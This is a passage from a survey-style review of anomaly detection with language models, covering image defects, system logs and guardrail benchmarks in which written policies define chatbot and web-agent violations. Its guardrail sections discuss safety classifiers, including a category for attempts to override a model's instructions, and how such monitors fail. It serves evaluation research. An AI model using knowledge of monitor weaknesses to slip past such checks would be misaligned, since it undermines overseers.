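GenAU is better than AnomalyCLIP at detecting defective images on VisA and Real-IAD but worse on MPDD, a set of images of metal parts. AnomalyCLIP is slightly better at ranking pixels. Pixel AUROC overstates how well all these detectors perform, because most pixels in each image are normal and easy to rank below an obvious defect. On VisA, GenAU's map alone gives an image AUROC of 0.853, and the verbal decision adds only 0.023.

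To improve question answering, Zhou and colleagues added examples of reasoning about defects to the training data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting model scored 5.22 out of 10 on questions about a defect's appearance and 6.43 on questions about its causes and consequences. Its general-purpose base model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, scored 3.57 and 5.44. But the added training lowered detection performance on VisA, from an image AUROC of 0.876 to 0.847, so the best detector and the best question-answerer were different versions of the same system.

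### Missing parts and video

A logical defect breaks a rule about what a picture should contain, such as that a bracket must have four screws. If one screw is missing, its place may look like ordinary bare metal, and a detector that compares patches will then find nothing unusual. GenAU has this weakness too, and its maps for missing components were faint and incomplete. In principle, a language model can apply the rule if the prompt or a reference picture supplies it and the model counts correctly, but there is little evidence that current models do this reliably. MMAD includes 1,566 images from MVTec LOCO AD, but its headline scores do not separate logical defects from scratches and dents. *M3-AD* also includes logical scenes, but its main comparison of detection accuracy covers only the other three kinds of image.

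To detect anomalies in video, some systems have a model describe selected frames and ask a language model to score the descriptions, while others give the frames directly to a vision-language model. Both approaches can miss short events. If a system examines one frame every ten seconds, a three-second event has only a 30% chance of appearing in an examined frame. Descriptions can also leave out important details, such as whether a person is picking up a bag or stealing it. Researchers often score these systems by AUROC over individual frames, so a long fight counts for much more than a brief theft. A security guard would care more about how many separate events the system catches and how many false alarms it raises in a day.

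## Labelled system logs: prompted models against trained and simple detectors

Servers and supercomputers record their activity as lines of text, so a language model can read their logs without conversion. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 on language models for log analysis. About two thirds of that work is on anomaly detection and on parsing, which turns raw lines into standard forms. On the usual benchmarks, language models fine-tuned on labelled logs score close to 1, while prompted models mostly score lower. However, the logs in these benchmarks are so repetitive that programs that only count messages can also score close to 1.

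### From log lines to labelled sessions

Four public datasets dominate the field. HDFS comes from the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores files as blocks spread over many machines. The other three come from supercomputers at US national laboratories: BGL (from Blue Gene/L, 4.7 million lines), Thunderbird (211 million lines) and Spirit (272 million lines). Experts labelled these three by hand, according to *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021).

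Most detectors first run a parser, such as Drain, which replaces the variable parts of each line with placeholders. For example, the invented line "Received block 8841 from 10.0.0.5" becomes the template "Received block * from *". HDFS has only 29 templates.

Researchers then group the lines. In HDFS, a session contains all the lines about one block, and the label applies to the whole session. Of the 575,061 sessions, 16,838 (2.9%) are anomalous. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) explains that a detector has to judge the session as a whole because a harmless line in an anomalous session has no label of its own. In BGL, each line has a label. Researchers usually cut the log into windows and call a window anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous line.

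The way log lines are grouped changes the base rate of anomalies. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) reports that 8.7% of BGL test items were anomalous with 100-line windows, about 18% with one-hour windows and 45.5% with sessions. With 100-line windows, the Thunderbird test set had 27 anomalies among 19,919 items. Two F1 scores reported on BGL can therefore be for quite different tasks.

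### Prompting against fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (September 2026) compared ways of adapting language models to the BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird logs. They adapted the models on earlier log entries and tested them on later ones. The table gives F1 for some of their methods.

| Method | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
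| Zero-shot prompt | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Few-shot prompt | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.449 | 0.598 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.526 | 0.609 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Llama 2 7B, output layer only | 0.880 | 0.691 | 0.981 | 0.851 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| RoBERTa | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
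| GPT-2 Medium | 0.983 | 0.626 | 0.103 | 0.570 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.984 | 0.795 | 0.979 | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.980 | 0.948 |

LoRA leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Prompt tuning trains a short series of vectors placed before the input. It learns from labelled logs, as fine-tuning does, although Bin Li and colleagues list it with the prompting methods. Only the first three rows show results for prompts written by a user, and these results are far below nearly all the others.

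Bin Li and colleagues probably prompted an older model, though their study is recent. They don't name the model, but its score for model size is the same as that of Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They also left out any reply without a valid label, as Yang and colleagues did for text.

They also do not report the share of anomalies in their test sets, which makes the prompted scores hard to interpret. If half of the items are anomalous, as in ATSADBench, the prompts do worse on average than a program that flags everything. If 3% are anomalous, that program scores only 0.06, and the prompts are of some use.

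Larger versions of GPT-2 did much better on HDFS but no better on BGL. On Thunderbird the score rose from 0.103 to 0.979, but the low score looks more like the result of a failed training run or a badly placed threshold than of too little capacity. GPT-2 Medium's precision there was 96%, but it found only 5% of the anomalies. RoBERTa, which has as many layers as GPT-2 Medium, averaged 0.983. Results on Thunderbird also don't separate good methods from mediocre ones, since training only Llama's output layer worked as well as LoRA.

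### Efficiency and noise

Bin Li and colleagues also rate ten of their configurations from 0 to 100 on speed, training effort, size and robustness. The training score is the percentage of weights that training leaves unchanged. LoRA scored 99.87, so it trained 0.13% as many weights as the model contains. Storing Llama 2's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, and average F1 stayed at 0.99.

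On the speed score, the fastest method tested gets 100 and the slowest gets 0. All ten configurations score above 89, so some method not listed here must have been far slower, and readers can't work out the actual times from the scores. Chain-of-thought prompting (92.0) scores as slightly faster than LoRA (89.6), which is odd if the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

To test robustness, they disturbed the structure of the logs, their meaning or the labels, at rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. Llama 2 with LoRA kept a high F1 throughout, and structural changes did the least harm. Their noise score is

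100 × (1 − |F1_clean − F1_noisy| / F1_clean),

averaged over the conditions. LoRA scored 99.9 and BART, another fine-tuned model, 91.0. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 100, because the formula rewards a detector for staying the same, even if it was poor to begin with.

### Prompted GPT-4 against parsers and classifiers

In the single-author paper *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (April 2026), Patel reports much better results for prompting. The prompted models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 8B, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives F1 scores.

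| Method | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and random forest | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.864 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.989 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.763 | 0.748 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, zero-shot | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.883 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.812 |
| GPT-4, structured prompt | 0.912 | 0.887 | 0.864 | 0.843 |
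| GPT-4, structured prompt, five-shot | 0.938 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.879 |

The structured prompt describes the system, adds timestamps and event frequencies, specifies the output format and lists words that suggest an anomaly, such as "error" and "fatal". When the prompt also includes examples, GPT-4 slightly outperforms the random forest, a supervised classifier, on every dataset except HDFS. Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, outperforms both. GPT-4 takes 890 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for the random forest.

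Inconsistencies in the paper make these figures less reliable. Patel gives the gain from the structured prompt as 8–12% in the introduction but about three percentage points in the results. On HDFS, GPT-4 with this prompt scores 0.912 without labels but 0.891 with 1% of the labels as examples. The methods section lists isolation forest, but the results table omits it, so the comparison includes no unsupervised detector.

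### Retrieved examples and added knowledge

*EnrichLog* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, December 2025) gives a prompted model much more help. The researchers built it in three steps.

1. A language model condenses the dataset's documentation, including its definition of an anomaly, into a short summary.
2. For representative lines from the past, the model receives the true label and the summary and explains why each line is normal or anomalous.
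3. For each new line, the system retrieves similar past lines with their labels and explanations.

The table gives F1 for Mistral 7B on 2,000 lines from each dataset. Liberty is another supercomputer log.

| | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of anomalies | 8% | 1.4% | 67% | 38% |
| Flagging every line | 0.147 | 0.028 | 0.800 | 0.550 |
| New line only | 0.391 | 0.076 | 0.907 | 0.656 |
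| With summary of documentation | 0.348 | 0.074 | 0.915 | 0.663 |
| With 100 fixed past lines | 0.184 | 0.036 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| With retrieved past lines (RAGLog) | 0.961 | 0.283 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| EnrichLog | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On its own, Mistral caught every anomaly in Thunderbird but raised about 25 alerts for each one. Adding only the summary changed little, and most of the improvement came from the retrieved lines and explanations. When Peng and colleagues generated the explanations without any documentation, F1 on BGL was still 0.984. Using the full documentation instead of the summary lowered it to 0.926. Results also depended on the model, and EnrichLog with Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of only 0.344 on Thunderbird.

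Peng and colleagues call EnrichLog "training-free", but it uses 20,000 labelled past log lines. They compare it only with other prompted systems, not with a classifier trained on the same labels. Even a lookup table of each template's usual label might do well, because on some of these datasets the template nearly always determines the label.

### Why simple detectors do so well

*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examined six public datasets, including HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird. Many deep detectors look for unusual sequences of otherwise normal events, but the review found that most anomalies in these datasets do not depend directly on sequence, and that simple techniques are enough for high detection rates. One such technique flags any session with a log template that never occurs in normal training sessions. Another counts how often each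 template occurs and flags unusual counts.

*A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) classifies anomalies by the information needed to detect them. In Thunderbird and Spirit, more than 99% are template anomalies, which a detector can recognise from the template without the surrounding lines. BGL has more anomalies that depend on context, and Peng and colleagues show that some BGL templates cover both normal and anomalous lines.

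These findings weaken the claim that a high score shows that a model understands logs. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (October 2026), Xiao, Sung and colleagues trained a logistic regression on template counts alone. With a random split of HDFS into training and test data, its F1 was 0.989, the same as that of Llama 2 7B with LoRA in Bin Li and colleagues' study. The two studies split the data differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 0.99 on HDFS evidently doesn't require a language model.

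### How random splits leak the answers

A random split is a problem because HDFS sessions repeat. Xiao and colleagues found only 589 distinct count vectors (lists of how often each template occurs) among the 575,061 sessions in HDFS. If 70% of the sessions are randomly assigned to training, a vector that occurs five times has a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of appearing only in the test set. In their random split, 99.95% of HDFS test sessions had the same count vector as some training session. For 100-line windows of BGL, the share was 88.39%.

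They then repeated the test with stricter splits. They kept all HDFS sessions with the same count vector on the same side of the split. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the windows and tested on the rest. The table gives average precision. XGBoost is a classifier that combines many decision trees, and an LSTM is a neural network for sequences. The "word" models use embeddings of the words in each template.

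| Average precision | HDFS, random | HDFS, vectors kept together | BGL, random | BGL, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Random forest on counts | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| XGBoost on counts | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| LSTM on template order | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
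| XGBoost on words | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Every model does worse, and the ranking changes. About 10% of the later BGL windows are anomalous, so an average precision of 0.205 is only about twice the chance level. Even when the data are split in time order, results from a single cutoff are unstable. When Xiao and colleagues tested four successive periods of BGL, XGBoost on counts scored from 0.332 to 0.902.

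Overlapping windows can make leakage worse. Patel uses windows of 20 lines that advance one line at a time, so neighbouring windows share 19 lines. The paper doesn't state how the windows were divided between training and test data. Bin Li and colleagues avoided random shuffling, but keeping the data in time order does little on its own to prevent leakage in HDFS, because 98% of its sessions have exactly the same sequence of templates as another session.

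Leakage helps any detector that learns from labelled logs, including fine-tuned language models and systems that retrieve labelled examples. A zero-shot prompt contains no earlier sessions to match, so repetition in the data probably explains part of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

BGL, split in time order, is a better test of whether a model's knowledge of language helps. Of its 2,746 templates, 1,222 appear for the first time in the test period, and 55.5% of the anomalous test windows contain at least one of them. A rule that flags new templates would therefore catch those windows, with an unknown number of false alarms. XGBoost did better with words than with counts here, plausibly because a new message can share words with old ones. But 418 of the new templates contained no word from the training period, and many of the words in those templates probably appear in a language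 model's pretraining data.

Xiao and colleagues tested no large language model, but *LogCDM* (2026) compares one with smaller detectors on BGL, split in time order. LogLLM, a fine-tuned combination of BERT and Llama, had an F1 of 0.916. LogCDM, a detector about 920 times smaller, scored 0.870, and NeuralLog, the best of the other small models, scored 0.835. The larger model therefore still leads under a stricter split, although its score is well below the 0.996 that Bin Li and colleagues report for LoRA on their own version of BGL.

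### Security logs from a new testbed

Researchers can also avoid the old datasets by producing new logs. For *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) recorded logins and simulated attacks on a Linux computer in August 2026 and condensed them into 75 scenarios, 51 of which counted as anomalies. They compared three language models with Wazuh, a security platform that applies fixed rules, and with OpenSearch's statistical anomaly detector, which uses a method related to isolation forest.

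| | Accuracy | Anomalies found | False alarms (of 24 normal scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 45 of 51 | 2 |
| Wazuh | 52.0% | 16 of 51 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 49.3% | 13 of 51 | 0 |
| Flagging everything | 68.0% | 51 of 51 | 24 |

The counts follow from the accuracies and miss rates that Henshaw and Karmakar report. Wazuh and OpenSearch missed most anomalies but raised almost no false alarms, so more sensitive settings might have narrowed the gap with Llama. Llama's advantage was largest on 20 borderline anomalies. It found 80% of them, while Wazuh found 20% and OpenSearch found 15%. GPT-OSS 20B, a larger open model, returned a usable reply for only five of the 20, but all five were correct.

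The language models had an easier task, however. Wazuh and OpenSearch processed the recorded events, while the models received written descriptions such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP". Somebody had already picked out the related events and described the suspicious pattern. The prompt also included the severity scale that Henshaw and Karmakar used for the true labels. Llama's result is evidence that it can judge a summary of suspicious activity, which could be useful for rechecking alerts from a detector that is cheaper to run. The experiment did not test whether Llama could find the same pattern in the raw log.

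## Benchmarks in which a written policy defines the violation

The benchmarks in this section use a written rule to define violations, whereas the log benchmarks relied on experts to decide which lines were anomalous. Suppose an online shop forbids its chatbot to quote delivery dates, because the courier sets the date and customers hold the shop to whatever the chatbot promises. But the chatbot writes a sentence such as "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday" in 300 of every 1,000 replies. All 300 replies violate the policy, although they are fluent, polite and ordinary.

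A detector that relies on rarity gives these replies low scores, as it does the meal claims above the 40-euro cap. Embedding distances are small because each of the 300 replies has many close neighbours, and a detector that adds up token probabilities, as AnoLLM does, gives the sentence a low score because its words are easy to predict. The highest scores go to replies such as an answer in Welsh about a discontinued kettle, which breaks no rule.

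If the shop drops its rule, the 300 replies become acceptable even though their text is unchanged. A classical detector computes a score s(x) from the reply x and the other replies, so its scores would stay the same, even with a better measure of rarity. Detecting violations requires a score s(x, P) that also depends on the policy P.

### What a fair simple baseline would be

Papers on policy violations seldom test isolation forest or local outlier factor (LOF). A one-class detector could learn a rule indirectly from replies that follow it, but these benchmarks often pair each conversation with its own policy, so the detector would have few examples for each rule.

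Researchers can also compare a language model with a program that gives the same answer every time, which shows what score is possible at a given base rate without reading the input. For the delivery rule, a short program could flag any reply that contains a weekday or a date. It would miss "the day after tomorrow" and wrongly flag "we are closed on Sunday", but a language model should still outperform it to justify the model's price. To measure how much the policy contributes, researchers can run the same language model with the policy deleted from its prompt.

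Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, come closest to a classical detector. They pass a conversation through an open language model, conditioned on the policy, and take the model's internal activations x at the last token. From compliant examples they estimate a mean μ and a matrix W that rescales the activations so that compliant ones vary equally in every direction. The score is

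s = ‖W(x − μ)‖,

computed on the 15 main directions. It is close to the Mahalanobis distance that *LLM as Detector* applied to table rows. On DynaBench, a benchmark described below, the best version reached an F1 of 0.860, compared with 0.701 for a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

One-class detection can therefore work on policy violations once a language model has combined the conversation with the rules. However, the method relied on labelled examples. GPT-4o wrote 100 compliant and violating examples for each of 12 policy categories, apparently from the rules in the test policies themselves, and some of the labelled violations were used to set the threshold. A logistic classifier trained on the same examples scored at most 0.638.

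### Fixed lists of harms and policies in the prompt

A guardrail model labels the inputs or outputs of another AI system as allowed or not allowed. Many such models, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, learn a fixed list of harms during training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another, trained on 1.19 million labelled samples. Its list covers violence, other illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods, copyright violations and attempts to override a model's instructions. None of these categories covers a statement about a delivery date.

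Other guardrail models read a policy in the prompt, so a company can change the rules by editing text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) both work this way. To motivate DynaGuard, the paper cites Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard list of harms includes refunds. The two kinds of model overlap somewhat, since Llama Guard also accepts extra categories in its prompt, but it was trained mainly on harms.

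### DynaBench: business rules and simulated conversations

Hoover and colleagues released DynaBench with DynaGuard in September 2025. They wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand these to 5,000. Typical rules forbid discounts or limit returns to orders from the last 60 days. The team then combined the rules into 40,000 policies and had small GPT models simulate conversations between a user and a company's chatbot. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, and a conversation counts as a violation if it breaks any rule.

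More human work went into the 543 test items. For each one, a person described how the chatbot breaks or respects the policy, and a language model helped write the conversation. Test policies have a median of ten rules and a maximum of 91. Some rules require counting. For example, the chatbot must transfer a customer after they have said "representative" four times, but not before.

| F1 | Average of six safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
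|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.721 | 0.131 |
| WildGuard | 0.800 | 0.209 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.540 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 0.688 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.769 | 0.701 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 0.811 | 0.731 |

The guardrail models with fixed lists do far worse on business rules than on harms. Llama Guard 3's score implies that it found only about 7% or 8% of the violations, unless most of its alerts were false. Hoover and colleagues had given it an extra category called "Policy Violations", so it did have access to the rules. (Rachmil and colleagues print 0.209 for Llama Guard 3, which is WildGuard's score here, so they probably copied the wrong row.)

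DynaGuard's score is less impressive than its lead suggests, because a program that flags every conversation would get an F1 of 0.667 if half of the test conversations contain a violation. Long policies are hard because errors accumulate across rules. If a model judges each rule correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it clears a compliant conversation 90% of the time under ten rules but only 40% of the time under 91.

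Training a model to apply written policies helps more than training it on safety data. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 0.267 to 0.759 after training on 40,000 DynaBench examples with labels only. Training on safety data raised it only to 0.333, even with reasoning examples and reinforcement learning. Small models still make many errors on the benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (September 2026), a model that reads policies, judges 71.8% of DynaBench items correctly.

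### PolicyGuardBench and the F1 of a constant answer

PolicyGuardBench, first released in October 2025, applies written rules to the actions of AI agents that operate websites. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe building it from 733 records of an agent's clicks and inputs on test websites, such as a shop and a map service. GPT-4o generated two or three rules from each record, such as not clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. The team then matched rules to records and kept 59,997 pairs, of which 42.4% are violations. Most labels come from gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that imitated a set of human labels.

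The table adds two programs that give the same answer every time.

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 0.424 | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard | 0.426 | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.425 | 0.595 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.424 | 0.595 |
| Always "no violation" | 0.576 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.575 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 0.690 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.896 | 0.877 |
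| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.898 | 0.868 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, trained on the benchmark | 0.901 | 0.876 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.905 | 0.888 |

Three of the four Llama Guard models call nearly every item a violation, and Llama Guard 2 calls almost nothing one. An F1 of 0.60 looks acceptable only because violations are so common here. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so

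F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

This gives 0.596 when p = 0.424 and 0.02 when p = 0.01. F1 also ignores true negatives, so the program's only penalty for flagging every compliant item is lower precision. Llama Guard has a higher F1 than Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama 3.1 8B makes many more correct decisions. Balanced accuracy, which MMAD uses for defects, would expose the problem.

Wen and colleagues write that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often classify clear violations as safe, but their results imply the opposite error, that the models often flag safe cases as violations. The way the models' replies were converted into labels might explain this discrepancy. On DynaBench, by contrast, Llama Guard 3 does miss most violations. Neither score reflects much ability to apply a rule. This is unsurprising, since these models did not learn to recognise clicking a link without confirmation as a harm.

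Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B, the base model for PolicyGuard, from 0.690 to 0.901. Versions trained without data from a given website averaged 0.908 on that website. But Gemma 3 12B, a general open model, came within 0.01 of PolicyGuard's accuracy without this training. PolicyGuard's main advantage is speed, at 22.5 milliseconds per item compared with 51.3 for Gemma.

In another test, Wen and colleagues cut off violating records after one to five actions and relabelled them. PolicyGuard's accuracy was 0.910 after one action and 0.819 after five. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading. Agents may also have rarely broken a rule after one action, which would make "no violation" nearly always right. Llama 3.2 3B flags only about 12% of complete records, yet it scored 0.909 after one action and 0.569 after five.

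### SafePyramid: exceptions, conditions and invented vocabulary

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafePyramid* that DynaBench rules such as "Never use emojis" test instruction following more than the ability to apply a safety policy. Their June 2026 benchmark contains 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to list every rule that the chatbot broke, usually five to seven. The table illustrates the levels of difficulty with invented versions of the delivery rule.

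| Level | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Separate rules, about half of them related to the topic but not triggered | "Never quote a delivery date"; "Never give out a courier's phone number" |
| L1 | Exceptions that waive a rule, and conditions that tighten one | "A date is allowed if the order confirmation already states it" |
| L2 | Similar exceptions and conditions in a fictional vocabulary that the policy defines | "A reply that fixes a landfall breaches the second ring" |

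The fictional vocabulary prevents a model from relying on safety rules it learned in training. The next table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model listed exactly the right rules.

| Exact matches (%) | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy at once* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
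| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| *One rule at a time* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

GPT-5.5 scores highest on the measure that gives credit for near misses, and Zhang and colleagues call it the best model. On exact matches, Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead on average. Both comparisons exclude refusals, which made up 7.9% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 5.1% for Claude.

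Exact matching is a strict measure because one wrong rule makes the whole list count as wrong, and the policies grow from 16 rules at L0 to 29 at L1 and 33 at L2. Zhang and colleagues also report a disagreement rate, which is the number of wrongly flagged and missed rules divided by the number of rules that appear in either the model's list or the correct one. For GPT-5.5 it is 10.3% at L0, 15.3% at L1 and 30.8% at L2. Combined with the average number of violated rules, these rates imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of individual rules at both L0 and L1, and between 6% and 9% at L2. Its fall in exact matches from L0 to L1 may therefore be due as much to longer policies as to exceptions, whereas the fictional vocabulary at L2 made it less accurate on individual rules.

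At L0, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who said it or whether the sentence denied it. Under the delivery rule, this would mean flagging "I can't promise that it will come on Thursday". Longer reasoning helped on the harder levels, although it mostly hurt the image models in the previous tests. On the measure with partial credit, GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 points higher at L1 and 14.5 points higher at L2 with its highest reasoning setting than with its lowest.

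Gpt-oss-safeguard improved from 2.0% to 42.3% at L1 when it judged one rule at a time. But Zhang and colleagues supplied each rule with the relevant parts of the policy, and a company would have to do this sorting itself or automate it. *Jev-Guard* (October 2026) trains a guardrail model to find the applicable policy in a tree of policies before judging the item. The model chose the correct policy in 93.1% of cases, and finding the policy and judging the item together took 240 milliseconds on average.

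### Whether the verdict follows the rule

A model can score well by flagging whatever usually looks improper, without applying the policy it received. Changing the policy while keeping the item the same tests this directly. *LPG* (2026) reports this test on Qwen3 4B and DynaGuard 8B. When the researchers deleted the whole policy, F1 fell below 0.06 for both models because they treated nearly everything as safe. The researchers then deleted only the rules that each conversation had broken, which made "safe" the right answer.

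Qwen3's verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first, while DynaGuard's changed in only 36%. DynaGuard seems to have learned what a violation looks like more than how to check a particular rule. Qwen3's 64% may overstate how well it checks rules, since without reasoning it had an F1 of only 0.269 with the full policy and probably answered "safe" too often to begin with.

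*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea in a benchmark for images. It pairs cases that share an image but require different decisions under two different policies. A model gets credit only if it decides both cases correctly, so one that ignores the policy and gives the same answer twice scores 0.

### Benchmarks that disagree about what is unsafe

Even benchmarks for harmful content apply different policies, often without stating them in the prompt. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), a paper on an open-source guardrail platform, calls this "policy inconsistency" and credits the Qwen3Guard team with the finding. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for items whose harmfulness depends on context. Strict mode counts these items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model on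 user requests.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 |

Both columns show the same model. Changing only how it treats borderline items lowers its score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by 14 on ToxicChat, so no single mode can do well on both. The reported average of 0.900 over seven benchmarks uses the better mode for each. Either mode alone averages about 0.86, slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard, a competing model. Part of the reported lead therefore comes from matching the strictness to each benchmark's labels.

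Wang and Li let the user choose which categories are active and set a threshold on the probability that the model's answer begins with "unsafe". The threshold adjusts strictness more finely than two modes can, but it cannot make a model detect something outside its list of harms, such as delivery dates. Their model scores 0.954 on replies in SafeRLHF, where no other model exceeds 0.705. It has no such lead on the similar BeaverTails, so it may have learned how SafeRLHF's annotators separated safe replies from unsafe ones.

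The datasets also differ in what they label. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that some label a user's request alone, while others label the request and reply together, and that some record whether an attack succeeded instead of whether the text breaks a policy. One remedy is to relabel the items under a single list of categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) does this for 32,460 items from nine datasets, using 15 categories, several language models and human adjudicators. Scores on the relabeled items are comparable with each other, but the common list is itself a policy, and a particular hospital or newspaper might reject it.

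### Labels written by models, and simulated violations

People checked only a small share of the labels in each of the three benchmarks.

| | Source of the labels | Human check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench, training set | GPT-4o | 743 conversations | 92.6% |
| DynaBench, test set | Handwritten descriptions | 25 conversations | 96.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | Mostly gpt-oss-120B | 287 pairs | 89.8% |
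| SafePyramid | Majority vote of three models | Random samples | Over 90% |

On PolicyGuardBench, the best models agree with the labels about as often as people do. Differences between scores near 0.90 are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, and a model trained on these labels may score higher by learning to repeat gpt-oss-120B's labeling mistakes.

Label errors matter more in SafePyramid because each case has so many labels. If 1% of the L2 labels were wrong, independently of each other, 28% of cases would contain at least one error, and a perfect reader could match the labels in at most 72% of cases. GPT-5.4, one of the three models that voted on the L2 labels, reproduced the full list in only 15.7% of L2 cases on a sample of the benchmark. This does not prove the labels wrong, because voting was an easier task in which the model had a checklist for each rule.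 Zhang and colleagues did not measure human performance, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap a careful human auditor could close.

The violations are artificial too. In DynaBench, the model that wrote the examples was given the rule the chatbot was supposed to break, so the breaches may be more obvious than accidental ones. In SafePyramid, language models wrote the policies to fit existing conversations. The agent records in PolicyGuardBench come from real runs on test websites, but GPT-4o wrote the rules afterwards, so the agent was not given the rules it is labeled as violating.

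Violations are probably much rarer in most real systems than in these benchmarks. PolicyGuard's scores imply that it finds about 82% of violations and wrongly flags about 4% of compliant records. In the benchmark, 94% of its alerts are correct. If only 1% of records contained a violation and these rates stayed the same, about 17% of its alerts would be correct.

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) used rules from the design documents of two systems in use at a company, one for human resources and one for its security team. GPT-4o, prompted with the rules and some examples, correctly classified 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs for the human resources system, and 70% and 68% for the security team's. Each figure is based on 100 selected items, so it could easily be off by several points. Finding the rules in the documents was harder than applying them. OpenAI's o1, the best of four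 models, found 53% of the requirements that security engineers had identified for the human resources system and 19% of those for the security team's.

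## Records of AI agents: planted faults, observed faults and transfer tests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a database or an e-mail account. An agent trajectory is the record of one run. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)},

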